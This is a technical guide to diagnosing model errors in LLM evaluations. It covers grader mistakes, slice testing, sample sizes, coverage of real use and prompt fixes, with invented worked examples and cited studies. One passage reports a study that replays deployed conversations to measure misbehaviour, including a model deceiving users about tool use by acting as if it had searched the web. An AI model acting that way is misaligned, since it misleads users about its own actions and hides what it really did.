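The largest named group is mostly a grading problem. In 20 of its 30 cases, the grader rejected a correct answer, such as 340 centimetres when the reference was 3.4 metres. Most of the errors about changed rules came from an old answer key. Only three errors in that group were real, including the model's outdated answer about the age for buying tobacco. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of questions about Mexican regulations, reports the same problem on a smaller scale in a real benchmark. One reference gave a tax amount that was no longer in force, so the grader marked all four models wrong for giving the current amount.

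Questions with an exception or negation were the smallest of the three named groups, but they now contain the most model errors. A team that started with the largest group would have spent its time on a group with fewer model errors.

To correct the error rate, the team removes the 50 defective items from the 1,500 confident answers and counts the 22 grader errors as right answers. That leaves 48 model errors among 1,450 answers, or 3.3%, down from 8%. This figure is still biased because the reviewers looked only at failures.

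The team therefore checks a random 200 of the 1,380 confident answers that the grader passed, and finds four that are wrong. To include them, it can calculate

$$\hat r=\frac{M+fP}{N-B}$$

where M is the number of confirmed model errors, P the number of passes, f the share of checked passes that were wrong, N the number of confident answers and B the number of defective items. With f at 2%, there are probably about 28 false passes, and the corrected error rate is (48 + 27.6) / 1,450, or about 5.2%. This assumes that the passes have no other defects, such as ambiguous questions that the team would also have to remove.

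Four false passes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval for the share of false passes is 0.8% to 5.0%, or about 11 to 69 wrong answers, so the corrected error rate could be roughly 4.1% to 8.1%. The upper end is almost the same as the original figure, even though 72 of the 120 logged errors were not model errors. If the team checked 800 passes and found the same share of false passes, the range would narrow to about 4.5% to 6.4%.

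The false passes also affect what the team concludes about calibration. A calibrated model would be wrong about 4% of the time in this band. If confidence on the remaining 1,450 answers is about the same, the model would seem slightly underconfident at the 3.3% error rate found by reviewing only failures. At the estimated 5.2%, it still seems slightly overconfident, although the interval comes so close to 4% that the excess could be due to chance.

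More than a third of the estimated model errors are false passes, and the reviewers have seen only four of those false passes. Any group in the table could therefore contain more model errors than its entry shows, including the units group, which the review had mostly cleared.

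## Testing a suspected weakness on new questions

The invented model seems to have a real weakness on questions with an exception or a negation, because reviewers attributed 16 of the 18 errors in that group to the model. But the team found this pattern by reading those errors, so they need new questions to confirm it.

### Why the original questions are not enough

Picking the worst kind of question out of many exaggerates its error rate. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 5% on every kind of question, and a team compares 20 kinds using 100 questions of each. The worst kind has a 73% chance of showing nine or more errors, almost twice the true rate. On new questions of that kind, the expected rate would still be 5%.

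An error log also leaves out questions of the same kind that the model answered correctly. Johnson and colleagues suspected that such omissions had misled people in their image study. They suggest that tools should show examples that contradict a suspected pattern, since most existing tools look for examples that resemble the failures. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites this study as evidence that a model that does badly on a discovered slice often doesn't do badly on the complete slice, meaning every input that fits the description.

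The tool SemSlicer collects the complete slice for a written criterion. Someone testing a program that detects toxic comments might enter the word "Muslim". SemSlicer turns this into a yes-or-no question about whether a text is related to Muslims. A person or a language model can then reword the question, and SemSlicer can add a few labelled examples. A language model answers the question for every text in the dataset, including those the program classified correctly, and the texts with a "yes" form the slice. A keyword search would miss many of them. In one set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the texts about a hotel's location, and a list of six words and phrases found 65%.

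Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. They measured its accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the slice that the tool finds with the share of its selections that belong there. The best setup, in which a person edited the question, averaged 76%, but its scores ranged from 96.5% for comments about transgender people to 11% for comments that refer to men. A fully automatic setup averaged 72% and still identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Labelling 6,000 comments cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

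If the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tested model's errors, they make a real weakness look smaller. For example, suppose a model has an error rate of 13% on questions with an exception and 4% on other questions. If a quarter of the questions selected for the exception slice don't contain one, the measured error rate for the slice drops to about 11%. The criterion for selecting questions may also need revising. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender, got many that merely contained gendered pronouns, and then realised they wanted texts about power imbalance.

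Suppose the team labels all 1,450 confident answers to sound questions this way and finds that 160 of the questions contain an exception or negation. The model got 16 of these wrong, an error rate of 10%, compared with 2.5% for the other 1,290 answers. The frequency of such questions therefore doesn't fully explain the number of errors in this group. But the 10% may be too high, because the team chose the group after seeing its errors.

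### Writing matched questions

Before writing any questions, the team should state the mechanism it suspects, in this case that the model applies the general rule and overlooks the exception. The team then writes matched pairs of questions, one with an exception or negation and one without.

| Version (invented example) | Question |
|---|---|
| With an exception | Every passenger except children under 12 pays a $5 fee. What do two adults and a ten-year-old pay in total? |
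| Matched | Every passenger aged 12 or over pays a $5 fee. What do two adults and a ten-year-old pay in total? |

The answer to both is $10, and a model that overlooks the exception would say $15. The two versions share their subject, numbers and answer, so none of these can explain a difference in error rates. The pairs should cover many subjects, or the test may reveal only a weakness with fares. The team must not select questions because the model fails them, as that would bring back the selection problem that new questions are meant to avoid.

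Someone who didn't write the questions should answer them without seeing the reference answers. The team should repair or drop any pair with a disputed answer before running the model. Many new questions are faulty. When *FailureScope* used GPT-5.4 to write tasks aimed at known weaknesses, only 1,203 of 2,424 passed validation. Questions with exceptions may also be harder to write correctly than their matched versions. If more of their reference answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would still appear to have the suspected weakness.

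### Choosing the sample size

The team should also fix the number of questions in advance. Otherwise it could keep adding questions until the result looks convincing. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates it expects in the two groups, the number needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the original evaluation's rates of 10% and 2.5%, the formula gives 160 questions per group. The 10% is probably too high, so the team chooses 200, enough to detect a difference between 9% and 2.5%.

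Detecting small differences between low error rates requires far larger samples. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts per group.

### Comparing the error rates

Using the same confidence signal and threshold as before, the invented model confidently gives wrong answers to 26 of the 200 questions with an exception or negation (13%) and 8 of the 200 matched ones (4%). The standard error of the difference is

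$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.13\times0.87}{200}+\frac{0.04\times0.96}{200}}=0.0275$$

The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 3.6 to 14.4 points (0.09 ± 1.96 × 0.0275). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

With 40 questions per group, similar error rates would have produced about five errors and two.

| Questions per group (invented example) | Errors with exception or negation | Errors without | Difference in points | Simple 95% interval | Newcombe 95% interval |
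|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 26 | 8 | 9.0 | 3.6 to 14.4 | 3.6 to 14.7 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | −4.8 to 19.8 | −6.0 to 21.6 |

The smaller test's result is compatible with either a large weakness or none. Even if the true rates were 13% and 4%, a test of this size would detect the difference only about three times in ten. Its simple interval is also too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that intervals based on the normal approximation usually understate uncertainty when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The last column uses Newcombe's method, which handles small samples better and widens the interval noticeably for 40 questions but hardly at all for 200.

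These calculations treat the two groups as independent, but each question has a partner. If b pairs have an error only in the version with the exception or negation, and c pairs only in the matched version, the standard error over n pairs is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the model got both versions wrong in four pairs, b would be 22 and c would be 4, and the interval would narrow to 4.2–13.8 points.

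Reusing templates has the opposite effect, because questions from one template tend to succeed or fail together. Kaur corrects the number of questions with the same kind of formula as the earlier one for correlated judges:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same template. If the 200 questions in each group came from 20 templates with ten questions each, a correlation of 0.1 would mean they provide only as much information as 105 independent questions. The original interval would widen to about 1.6 to 16.4 points. The Python library *evalci* (2026) performs paired and clustered comparisons using the results for each question.

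The team should also compare all errors, including those below the confidence threshold. If exceptions made the model less confident, it could make more mistakes on them overall but fewer confident ones. The team should then read the 26 wrong answers. If most of them follow the general rule, like the $15 answer, they support the suspected mechanism. If they vary widely, the questions may be difficult for some other reason.

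### Ruling out other explanations

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend analysing a benchmark's errors to see whether they are related to a confounder, something that affects the score but isn't what the benchmark is meant to measure. For example, 21% of the benchmarks they reviewed required a structured output format such as JSON, so a model could fail because of the format even if it could otherwise answer correctly. They suggest testing formatting skill separately and allowing retries.

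Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as a worked example. Its creators present it as a test of reasoning, but the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. A wrong answer could come from a failure in any of the three, and the creators did not analyse the errors. Bean and colleagues recommend letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that arithmetic mistakes don't count as failures of reasoning.

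In the invented test, sentence length could be a confounder if questions with exceptions tend to be longer. The team could add a third group of questions that are as long as the ones with exceptions but contain none. If the model also got 13% of this group wrong, length would be a better explanation than exceptions.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and only one expert coded most of the papers in detail. Its percentages show how often papers reported a practice, but they don't measure how much a missing check distorted the scores.

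It also found that 12% of the benchmarks used only items from readily available datasets, and another 27% used some. This can limit what a benchmark tests. For example, questions from an exam that bans calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

### Comparing the evaluation with real use

To find coverage gaps, a team can sort a random sample of real requests and its evaluation questions into the same categories, then compare the shares. If w_k is the share of category k in use and r_k is the model's error rate on it, the expected error rate in use is

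$$r_{\text{use}}=\sum_k w_k r_k$$

Suppose questions with an exception or negation make up 11% of the invented evaluation but 30% of what users ask. If the error rate is 13% on those questions and 4% on the rest, the overall rate would be 5.0% on the evaluation and 6.7% for users. This assumes that the questions the team wrote are about as hard as the ones users ask.

Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, compared benchmarks with data on more than four million Claude prompts, which Anthropic matched to occupational tasks. They assigned the 100 most common tasks, which covered just over half of all prompts, to six capabilities. Reviewing work, such as correcting homework or improving an email, was relevant to 59% of this use, but they found no widely adopted benchmark that explicitly tested it. They also found none for data structuring, but it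 accounted for only 4%, so the gap for reviewing work matters more. Miller and Tang made these assignments themselves, and people's use of AI has probably changed since early 2025.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, using GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 AI agent benchmarks to a US government list of occupations. Most benchmark effort went into computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Two human annotators and the model agreed on about 90% of the matches in a sample of 90. But employment figures don't show what people ask a particular product to do, so a team still needs data from its own users.

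Even products with the same purpose can receive different mixes of tasks. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 developer sessions with a JetBrains coding assistant. New features and bug fixes made up 94% of the tasks in the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro but less than half of the developers' messages. Developers also asked for explanations, plans and code reviews. Three public collections of coding conversations each had a different mix of tasks, and none matched the JetBrains sessions.

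Slinko and colleagues measure how far a benchmark's mix P is from the mix in use Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac12\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k},\qquad m_k=\frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

The difference between the two mixes is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. It is calculated separately for session length, type of request and order of requests, and the results are combined into a score from 0 to 100. Splitting SWE-Bench Pro tasks into several messages gave a score of 59.6, and adding questions about the code raised it to 77.8.

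A good overall score can hide a gap in one category. In the invented example, the divergence between an 11% share and a 30% share is only about 0.04, even though the evaluation has far too few questions with exceptions. Individual category shares are more useful for deciding which questions to add.

### How many questions a slice needs

As with missing a category of errors, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the model's error rate on the slice. To keep this chance below 5%, a team needs

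$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| True error rate on the slice | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Estimating an error rate takes more questions than finding a single error. An evaluation of 2,000 questions that mirrors use would include about 40 on a subject that makes up 2% of requests. If the model were wrong on 1% of questions on that subject, there would be a 67% chance of seeing no errors. A 95% chance of seeing at least one would require 299 questions on the subject, or about 15,000 in total if they were sampled at random. Deliberately adding questions on the subject requires fewer questions overall, and the results can then be weighted by each subject's share of actual requests.

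Adding more questions doesn't help if they are the wrong kind. Kaur points out that a model can answer perfectly on one mix of inputs and still have any error rate on another, unless something links the two. She found that two common safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, had little in common with 9,089 real chatbot queries. The comparison covered only ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

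### Building test items from real use

Real requests can fill coverage gaps, but the way a team selects them can create new gaps. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta turns developers' sessions with a coding assistant into test tasks. Each task keeps the developer's original prompt and uses tests that fail before the code change and should pass after it. Automatic filters remove requests that tests can't check and tests that don't depend on the change. Five frontier models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks.

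The filters exclude requests such as explaining code, so the benchmark can't reveal weaknesses on those tasks. The pipeline also uses only sessions that led to merged code changes accepted by developers, so it may miss requests where the assistant failed so badly that the developer gave up.

*Trace2Eval* (2026) narrows about 20,000 coding-agent sessions down to 129 tasks, aiming to preserve the mix of requests while requiring tasks difficult enough to distinguish between agents. A category that makes up 5% of use would have only six or seven tasks. Scoring matters too. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that WildBench, a benchmark drawn from real chat logs, includes multi-turn conversations but scores only a single response.

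OpenAI has tested a more direct method, which is to replay real conversations with a new model before its release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations stripped of identifying details, kept everything up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They studied about 1.3 million conversations and measured misbehaviour such as deceiving users about tool use. The same method could estimate the rate of confident errors if someone could check the answers.

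When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. Test prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right 54% of the time on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4, the replays' forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for a model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

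Teams without access to user logs can replay public conversations. Forecasts using WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent OpenAI data. Teams can't rely on either source to reveal very rare failures or problems with uses that don't exist yet.

### Keeping new items out of training

Test items taken from users' conversations are especially likely to leak into training, because developers may also train models on those conversations. The team should reserve conversations for testing before anyone builds a training set, and keep both them and their near-copies out of training. If the team tests a model through an outside provider, it should check whether the provider may train on the prompts.

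Answers can also leak during the test. Some prompts in Meta's data included the identifier of the code change that solved the task, which an agent could have looked up, so Jha and colleagues removed them. They also regularly replace old tasks with new ones, partly so that the tasks are newer than the models' training data.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and adding a canary string, a unique marker that helps developers find a benchmark in their training data. A benchmark can lose value even if no model trains on it, because developers gradually choose methods that suit its questions. The team should therefore use one set of questions to develop a fix and leave another set unseen until the fix is ready to test.

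## Finding out whether a prompt change is enough

The easiest fix for the invented model's trouble with exceptions would be to add a line to its prompt, such as "State any exception before you answer." This may be enough if the model can apply exceptions but often skips them. It won't help if the model can't apply them or lacks a fact that the answer depends on.

### Does the model have the knowledge or skill?

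A team can test whether a prompt change is enough by sampling more answers, rewording the question, supplying a fact the model may lack, or breaking the task into steps. In the earlier example, every passenger except children under 12 pays a $5 fee. If the model charged two adults and a ten-year-old $15 instead of $10, the team could ask who has to pay, then how many people that is, and then what they owe. If the model now answers $10, it can do each step, and a prompt that asks for those steps might work. If it lists the child among the people who pay, it misunderstands the exception, and reminding it to state the exception is less likely to help.

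To answer the question about the minimum age for buying tobacco in the United States, the model has to know the current law. If it changes its answer from 18 to 21 after a hint that the law changed in 2019, it probably had the new age stored, though 21 is also an easy guess. If it answers correctly only when the prompt states the new age, it may not have the fact stored, and the team will probably need retrieval or training.

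Repeated sampling is weaker evidence than it seems. Random guessing on a four-option question produces at least one right answer in ten samples 94% of the time. Never seeing the right answer isn't conclusive either. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples but could rank it above every wrong candidate.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it without that text. Two of the four questions asked about the fact in reverse, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead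 of where Oasis played theirs.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third of them directly. When the models reasoned before answering, that share fell to 11% or 12%. In models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not encoded. Asking a model to reason first is therefore worth trying on factual errors, but it helps little with facts the model never stored.

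The definitions make the gap between storage and recall look larger, because a fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests but as known only if it passed all four. Models have also probably seen Wikipedia in training. They would presumably lack many more of the facts about a company's internal rules.

A hint can also show that a model could have reached the correct answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. The correct token reveals part of the answer, so a correct completion doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. But the models also solved most of these questions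 without the hint, by sampling their own reasoning. The method can't be used as a fix because someone has to know the answer first.

The model's hidden states are also an imperfect guide to what it knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

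### Confident errors despite a known answer

A model can answer a question correctly every time and then get it wrong with high confidence when someone adds a few harmless sentences to the prompt. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, call such errors CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". They identified them in three steps:

1. They asked a question plainly and collected six answers, one using the most probable tokens and five sampled with some randomness. They kept the question only if all six were correct.
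2. They asked it again after a preamble. In one preamble, a child wanted help with a school project. In another, which contained deliberate typing errors, a student named Bob only needed to pass a test.
3. If the new answer was wrong, they checked whether the model's certainty was above a threshold. They measured certainty by the probability of the first answer token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

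Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known questions had confidence above the threshold. These confident errors tended to recur on the same questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, 27% of the questions with a confident error under either preamble had one under both, compared with about 4% for equally large random sets of errors.

The grader could have inflated these figures because it required an exact match with the reference. Simhi and colleagues found that it rejected synonyms and small variations, so they filtered out every doubtful case. This removed 10% to 45% of the apparent errors, probably including some real ones.

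Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, place these errors in a broader scheme with one axis for knowledge and one for certainty.

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the right answer | Certainty misalignment (the CHOKE errors) | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the right answer | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

They used the same six-answer test on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models answered about two thirds of the trivia questions correctly all six times and about 30% incorrectly every time. When given other prompts, including ordinary requests for help and instructions to be truthful, they got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, questions and prompt. For instance, Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for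 truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known questions had high certainty. Multiplying the two upper limits gives about 6%, so the models made confident errors on at most about 6% of the known questions.

Simhi and colleagues tested whether the knowledge axis reflected a real difference by shifting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with correct answers. The shift adds no outside facts, so it should help only if the model already has the answer. On trivia questions, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of those on unknown ones. This difference supports the scheme, but the method left most errors on known questions uncorrected.

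The six-answer test also counted some answers as "known" that were only fairly reliable, since a model that answers a question correctly 90% of the time has a 53% chance of getting six out of six. The researchers chose the prompts that provoked the errors, and they acknowledge that errors in ordinary use may have other causes. Even among questions whose answers counted as known for two models, the models mostly failed on different ones, so a team has to run the test on its own model.

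Prompting may be a poor remedy for confident errors. Simhi and colleagues compared ways of preventing them, and two prompting methods, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer, did worst. Methods that relied on certainty did somewhat better, and probes on the hidden states did best. A prompt that reduces errors overall can therefore fail to prevent most of the confident ones.

### Three instructions on 532 questions

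*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested the effect of cautious instructions. GPT-4.1 mini answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subject areas under three instructions, and stated its confidence each time. One forced it to answer. Another let it abstain if the question was too vague to answer responsibly. The last told it to criticise its own answer before deciding whether to give it. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions.

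| Instruction | Answered | Right | Wrong | Wrong with high confidence (about 0.8 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 532 (100%) | 340 | 192 | 112 (21.1%) |
| Cautious abstention | 227 (42.7%) | 169 | 58 | 15 (2.8%) |
| Self-critique | 304 (57.1%) | 205 | 99 | 34 (6.4%) |

Cautious abstention removed 97 confident errors but also 171 right answers. Self-critique removed 78 confident errors and 135 right answers. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a confident error is than a missing answer.

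Self-critique was only slightly better than chance at choosing which questions to skip. It cut the number of answers by 43% and the number of wrong answers by 48%. Confident errors fell by 70%, partly because the model stated lower confidence in the wrong answers it still gave. Lower stated confidence helps if the system acts on it, but the user still gets a wrong answer.

The effect also varied by subject. Okutomi used a version of the Brier score with a penalty of 0.25 for every abstention. By this measure, self-critique helped most in medical epidemiology and social statistics, while scores got worse in technical standards, literature and entertainment. Each subject had only 35 to 64 questions, so some of these differences may be chance. Self-critique tended to help most in subjects where forced answers were most often wrong.

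Okutomi also tested whether a small disturbance affects confident errors more than correct answers. The experiment added random noise to the numbers that represent a question inside three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then measured how far the final hidden state moved. It compared 40 questions that GPT-4.1 mini had answered confidently and correctly with 40 it had answered confidently but wrongly. The hidden states moved about equally far for both groups. A prompt asking for self-critique made the states move less in all three models, but it did not make the models more accurate.

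These results don't support using instability to find confident errors, which fits the earlier evidence on self-consistent errors. But they are a weak test of the idea, because the study grouped the questions by GPT-4.1 mini's errors, and the open models may have answered those questions differently. The study is also small. Okutomi, its only author, compiled the questions with some drafting help from language models, and no independent annotators checked the answers.

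### Is the model or the grader sensitive to wording?

Before changing a prompt, a team needs to know how much of the difference in scores between wordings comes from the grading method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 wordings of the instructions for each benchmark. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, when a program took the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead compared the model's written answers with the reference answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

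Rule-based scoring seems to be a problem only when it is crude. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the model grader's. Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the evaluation.

That conclusion holds better for average accuracy than for individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 wordings. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of the questions got the same mark every time. On GPQA Diamond, only 52% did, so the wording affected whether Gemma's answer was right on almost half of them. They treat these figures as evidence of stability, but changes in individual answers can cancel out in an average.

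The same distinction applies to a result from Calderon and colleagues, who compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions. They found no significant difference in 104 tests, but the tests compared overall distributions of scores, so a particular fact could still be accessible under one wording and not the other.

When a model grades the outputs, a team should first choose the grader's prompt by comparing the grader's labels with human labels under different prompts, and then keep that prompt fixed. Otherwise, the team may mistake a change in the grading for an improvement in the model. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) makes this comparison for three prompts with a GPT-5 mini grader and finds no significant difference between two of them.

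### Comparing the old and new prompts answer by answer

Suppose the hypothetical team adds its instruction to state the exception first and reruns the 200 questions that contain an exception or negation. The new prompt corrects 9 of the 26 confident errors but turns 3 right answers into confident errors, so the total falls from 26 to 20, or from 13% to 10% of the questions.

The other 188 answers did not change between right and confidently wrong, so they carry no information about which prompt is better. If the instruction made no difference, each of the 12 changes would be equally likely to be a repair or a break, like a coin toss. The exact form of McNemar's test calculates how often 12 tosses would be at least as lopsided as 9 to 3. With b repairs and c breaks, where b is not equal to c, it is

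$$p=2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac12\right)^{b+c}=\frac{2\,(1+12+66+220)}{4096}\approx0.15$$

If the instruction had no effect, a result at least this lopsided would still occur about 15% of the time, so the team can't yet tell whether the instruction helps. The 95% interval for the improvement, from the paired formula in the previous section, runs from −0.4 to 6.4 percentage points. If three quarters of the changes really are repairs, the team would need about 500 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

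*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which runs the same 164 programming problems under 27 prompt conditions, uses a common approximation to this test:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

This gives 3.0 for the invented result, or a p-value of about 0.08, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The exact test is safer when few answers change.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 comparisons, a sample-size formula for independent groups required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

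The larger test should use the questions the team kept unseen while developing the fix. If the team samples answers randomly, it should also run the old prompt twice to see how many answers change by chance. Otherwise, it could credit the new instruction with chance repairs. If the team picks the best of many wordings, the scores used to pick it will exaggerate its benefit. The same selection effect exaggerates the error rate of a kind of question picked because it scored worst.

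A team testing a self-critique prompt should also compare it with simply asking the model to answer again, because a second attempt could itself improve accuracy. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) separates the effect of answering again from the effect of the draft in systems where one model works from another's draft. With one pair of models, solving the questions again raised accuracy on GPQA from 33% to 90%, while the structure and content of the draft made no significant difference. With another pair in a different setup, the draft's content did help.

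### Counting what the new prompt breaks

A prompt change can also remove a confident error by making the model abstain rather than answer correctly. If four of the nine repaired answers in the invented test had become "I don't know", the number of confident errors would be the same, but users would gain only five right answers while still losing three. The team should therefore count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately under each prompt.

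The team should also test questions without an exception, since a model told to state an exception may make one up. These questions are 70% of what the invented model's users ask. The instruction seems to prevent confident errors on 3% of the questions with an exception, which is 0.9% of all requests. New errors on 1.3% of the other questions would cancel that gain. Even if a test of 200 such questions found no new errors, the 3/n approximation would put the upper limit on the rate of new errors at 1.5%, so the team would need a larger sample to rule out a rate of 1.3%.

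Instructions that sound sensible can make a model give many more false answers. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) gave models questions about news events, each with a passage that supported a false answer. The baseline prompt told models to use both the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted. The "Verify" prompt told them to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from it or abstain. OpenAI's o4-mini was tested with both prompts on 1,825 questions about events before its knowledge cutoff. Compared with the baseline, "Verify" switched it to the false answer on 976 questions and away from it on six, raising its rate of false answers from 34% to 87%.

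"Verify" also did harm when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92% to 63%, almost entirely because it abstained on questions it had answered correctly before. In one example, o4-mini could name the caucus that two members of the US Congress tried to form in 2021. Under "Verify", it repeated the wrong name from a false passage but abstained when a true passage contained the right one.

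Lai and Huang traced the damage to the rule that the passage takes priority. On 902 questions about later events, that rule alone increased false answers, and adding the check reduced them. For the earlier events, a different prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge restored 83% to 99% of the answers that "Verify" had displaced, depending on the model. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the passages and graded the answers. GPT-5.1 agreed with its grades on 92% of a sample of 200, so grading errors are unlikely to explain changes this large.

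The effect of "Verify" also depended on the model and on whether it could answer the question without a passage. For DeepSeek-V3, false answers about the earlier events rose by 16 percentage points on questions it could answer that way and hardly at all on the others. Across all the events after the models' knowledge cutoffs, "Verify" increased false answers only in o4-mini and reduced them by 12 points in Llama 4 Maverick. A team should therefore report results separately for questions the model can and cannot answer without a passage, try several wordings of the same instruction, and repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

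## When the remedy lies in the system, the training or the architecture

With the new prompt, the invented model still made 20 confident errors on 200 questions that contain an exception or negation. When rewording the prompt isn't enough, people often call the problem "architectural", but they use the word for faults at three levels. The system around the model includes its search tool, its calculator, any program that checks its answers and the people who review them. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The network itself determines how the model splits text into tokens, how much text it can use at once and how much computation it can do before it writes the next token.

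It makes sense to look for faults in the system first, because a team can often change it within days. Training requires access to the weights and a supply of correct answers, and changing the architecture usually means training a new model.

### Replacing one part of the system

A fault lies in the system if the same model answers correctly after the team replaces one part of the system around it. In the invented record about Kazakhstan's capital, the search tool had returned a page from May 2021. The team can ask the question again with a current page. If the model now answers "Astana", the search step was at fault, and the team should update its documents. If it still answers "Nur-Sultan", it is not using the page, so better search won't help. The team should also try the question without any page. If the model then answers "Astana", it had the right name stored, and the old page caused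 the error.

Tools allow the same kind of test. If an answer depends on a calculation, the team can insert the correct result by hand and let the model finish. If the answer is still wrong, that points to a fault after the tool step. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) sorts 15 kinds of failure by where they arise and warns that developers often blame the model's reasoning when a tool has failed or its data format has changed.

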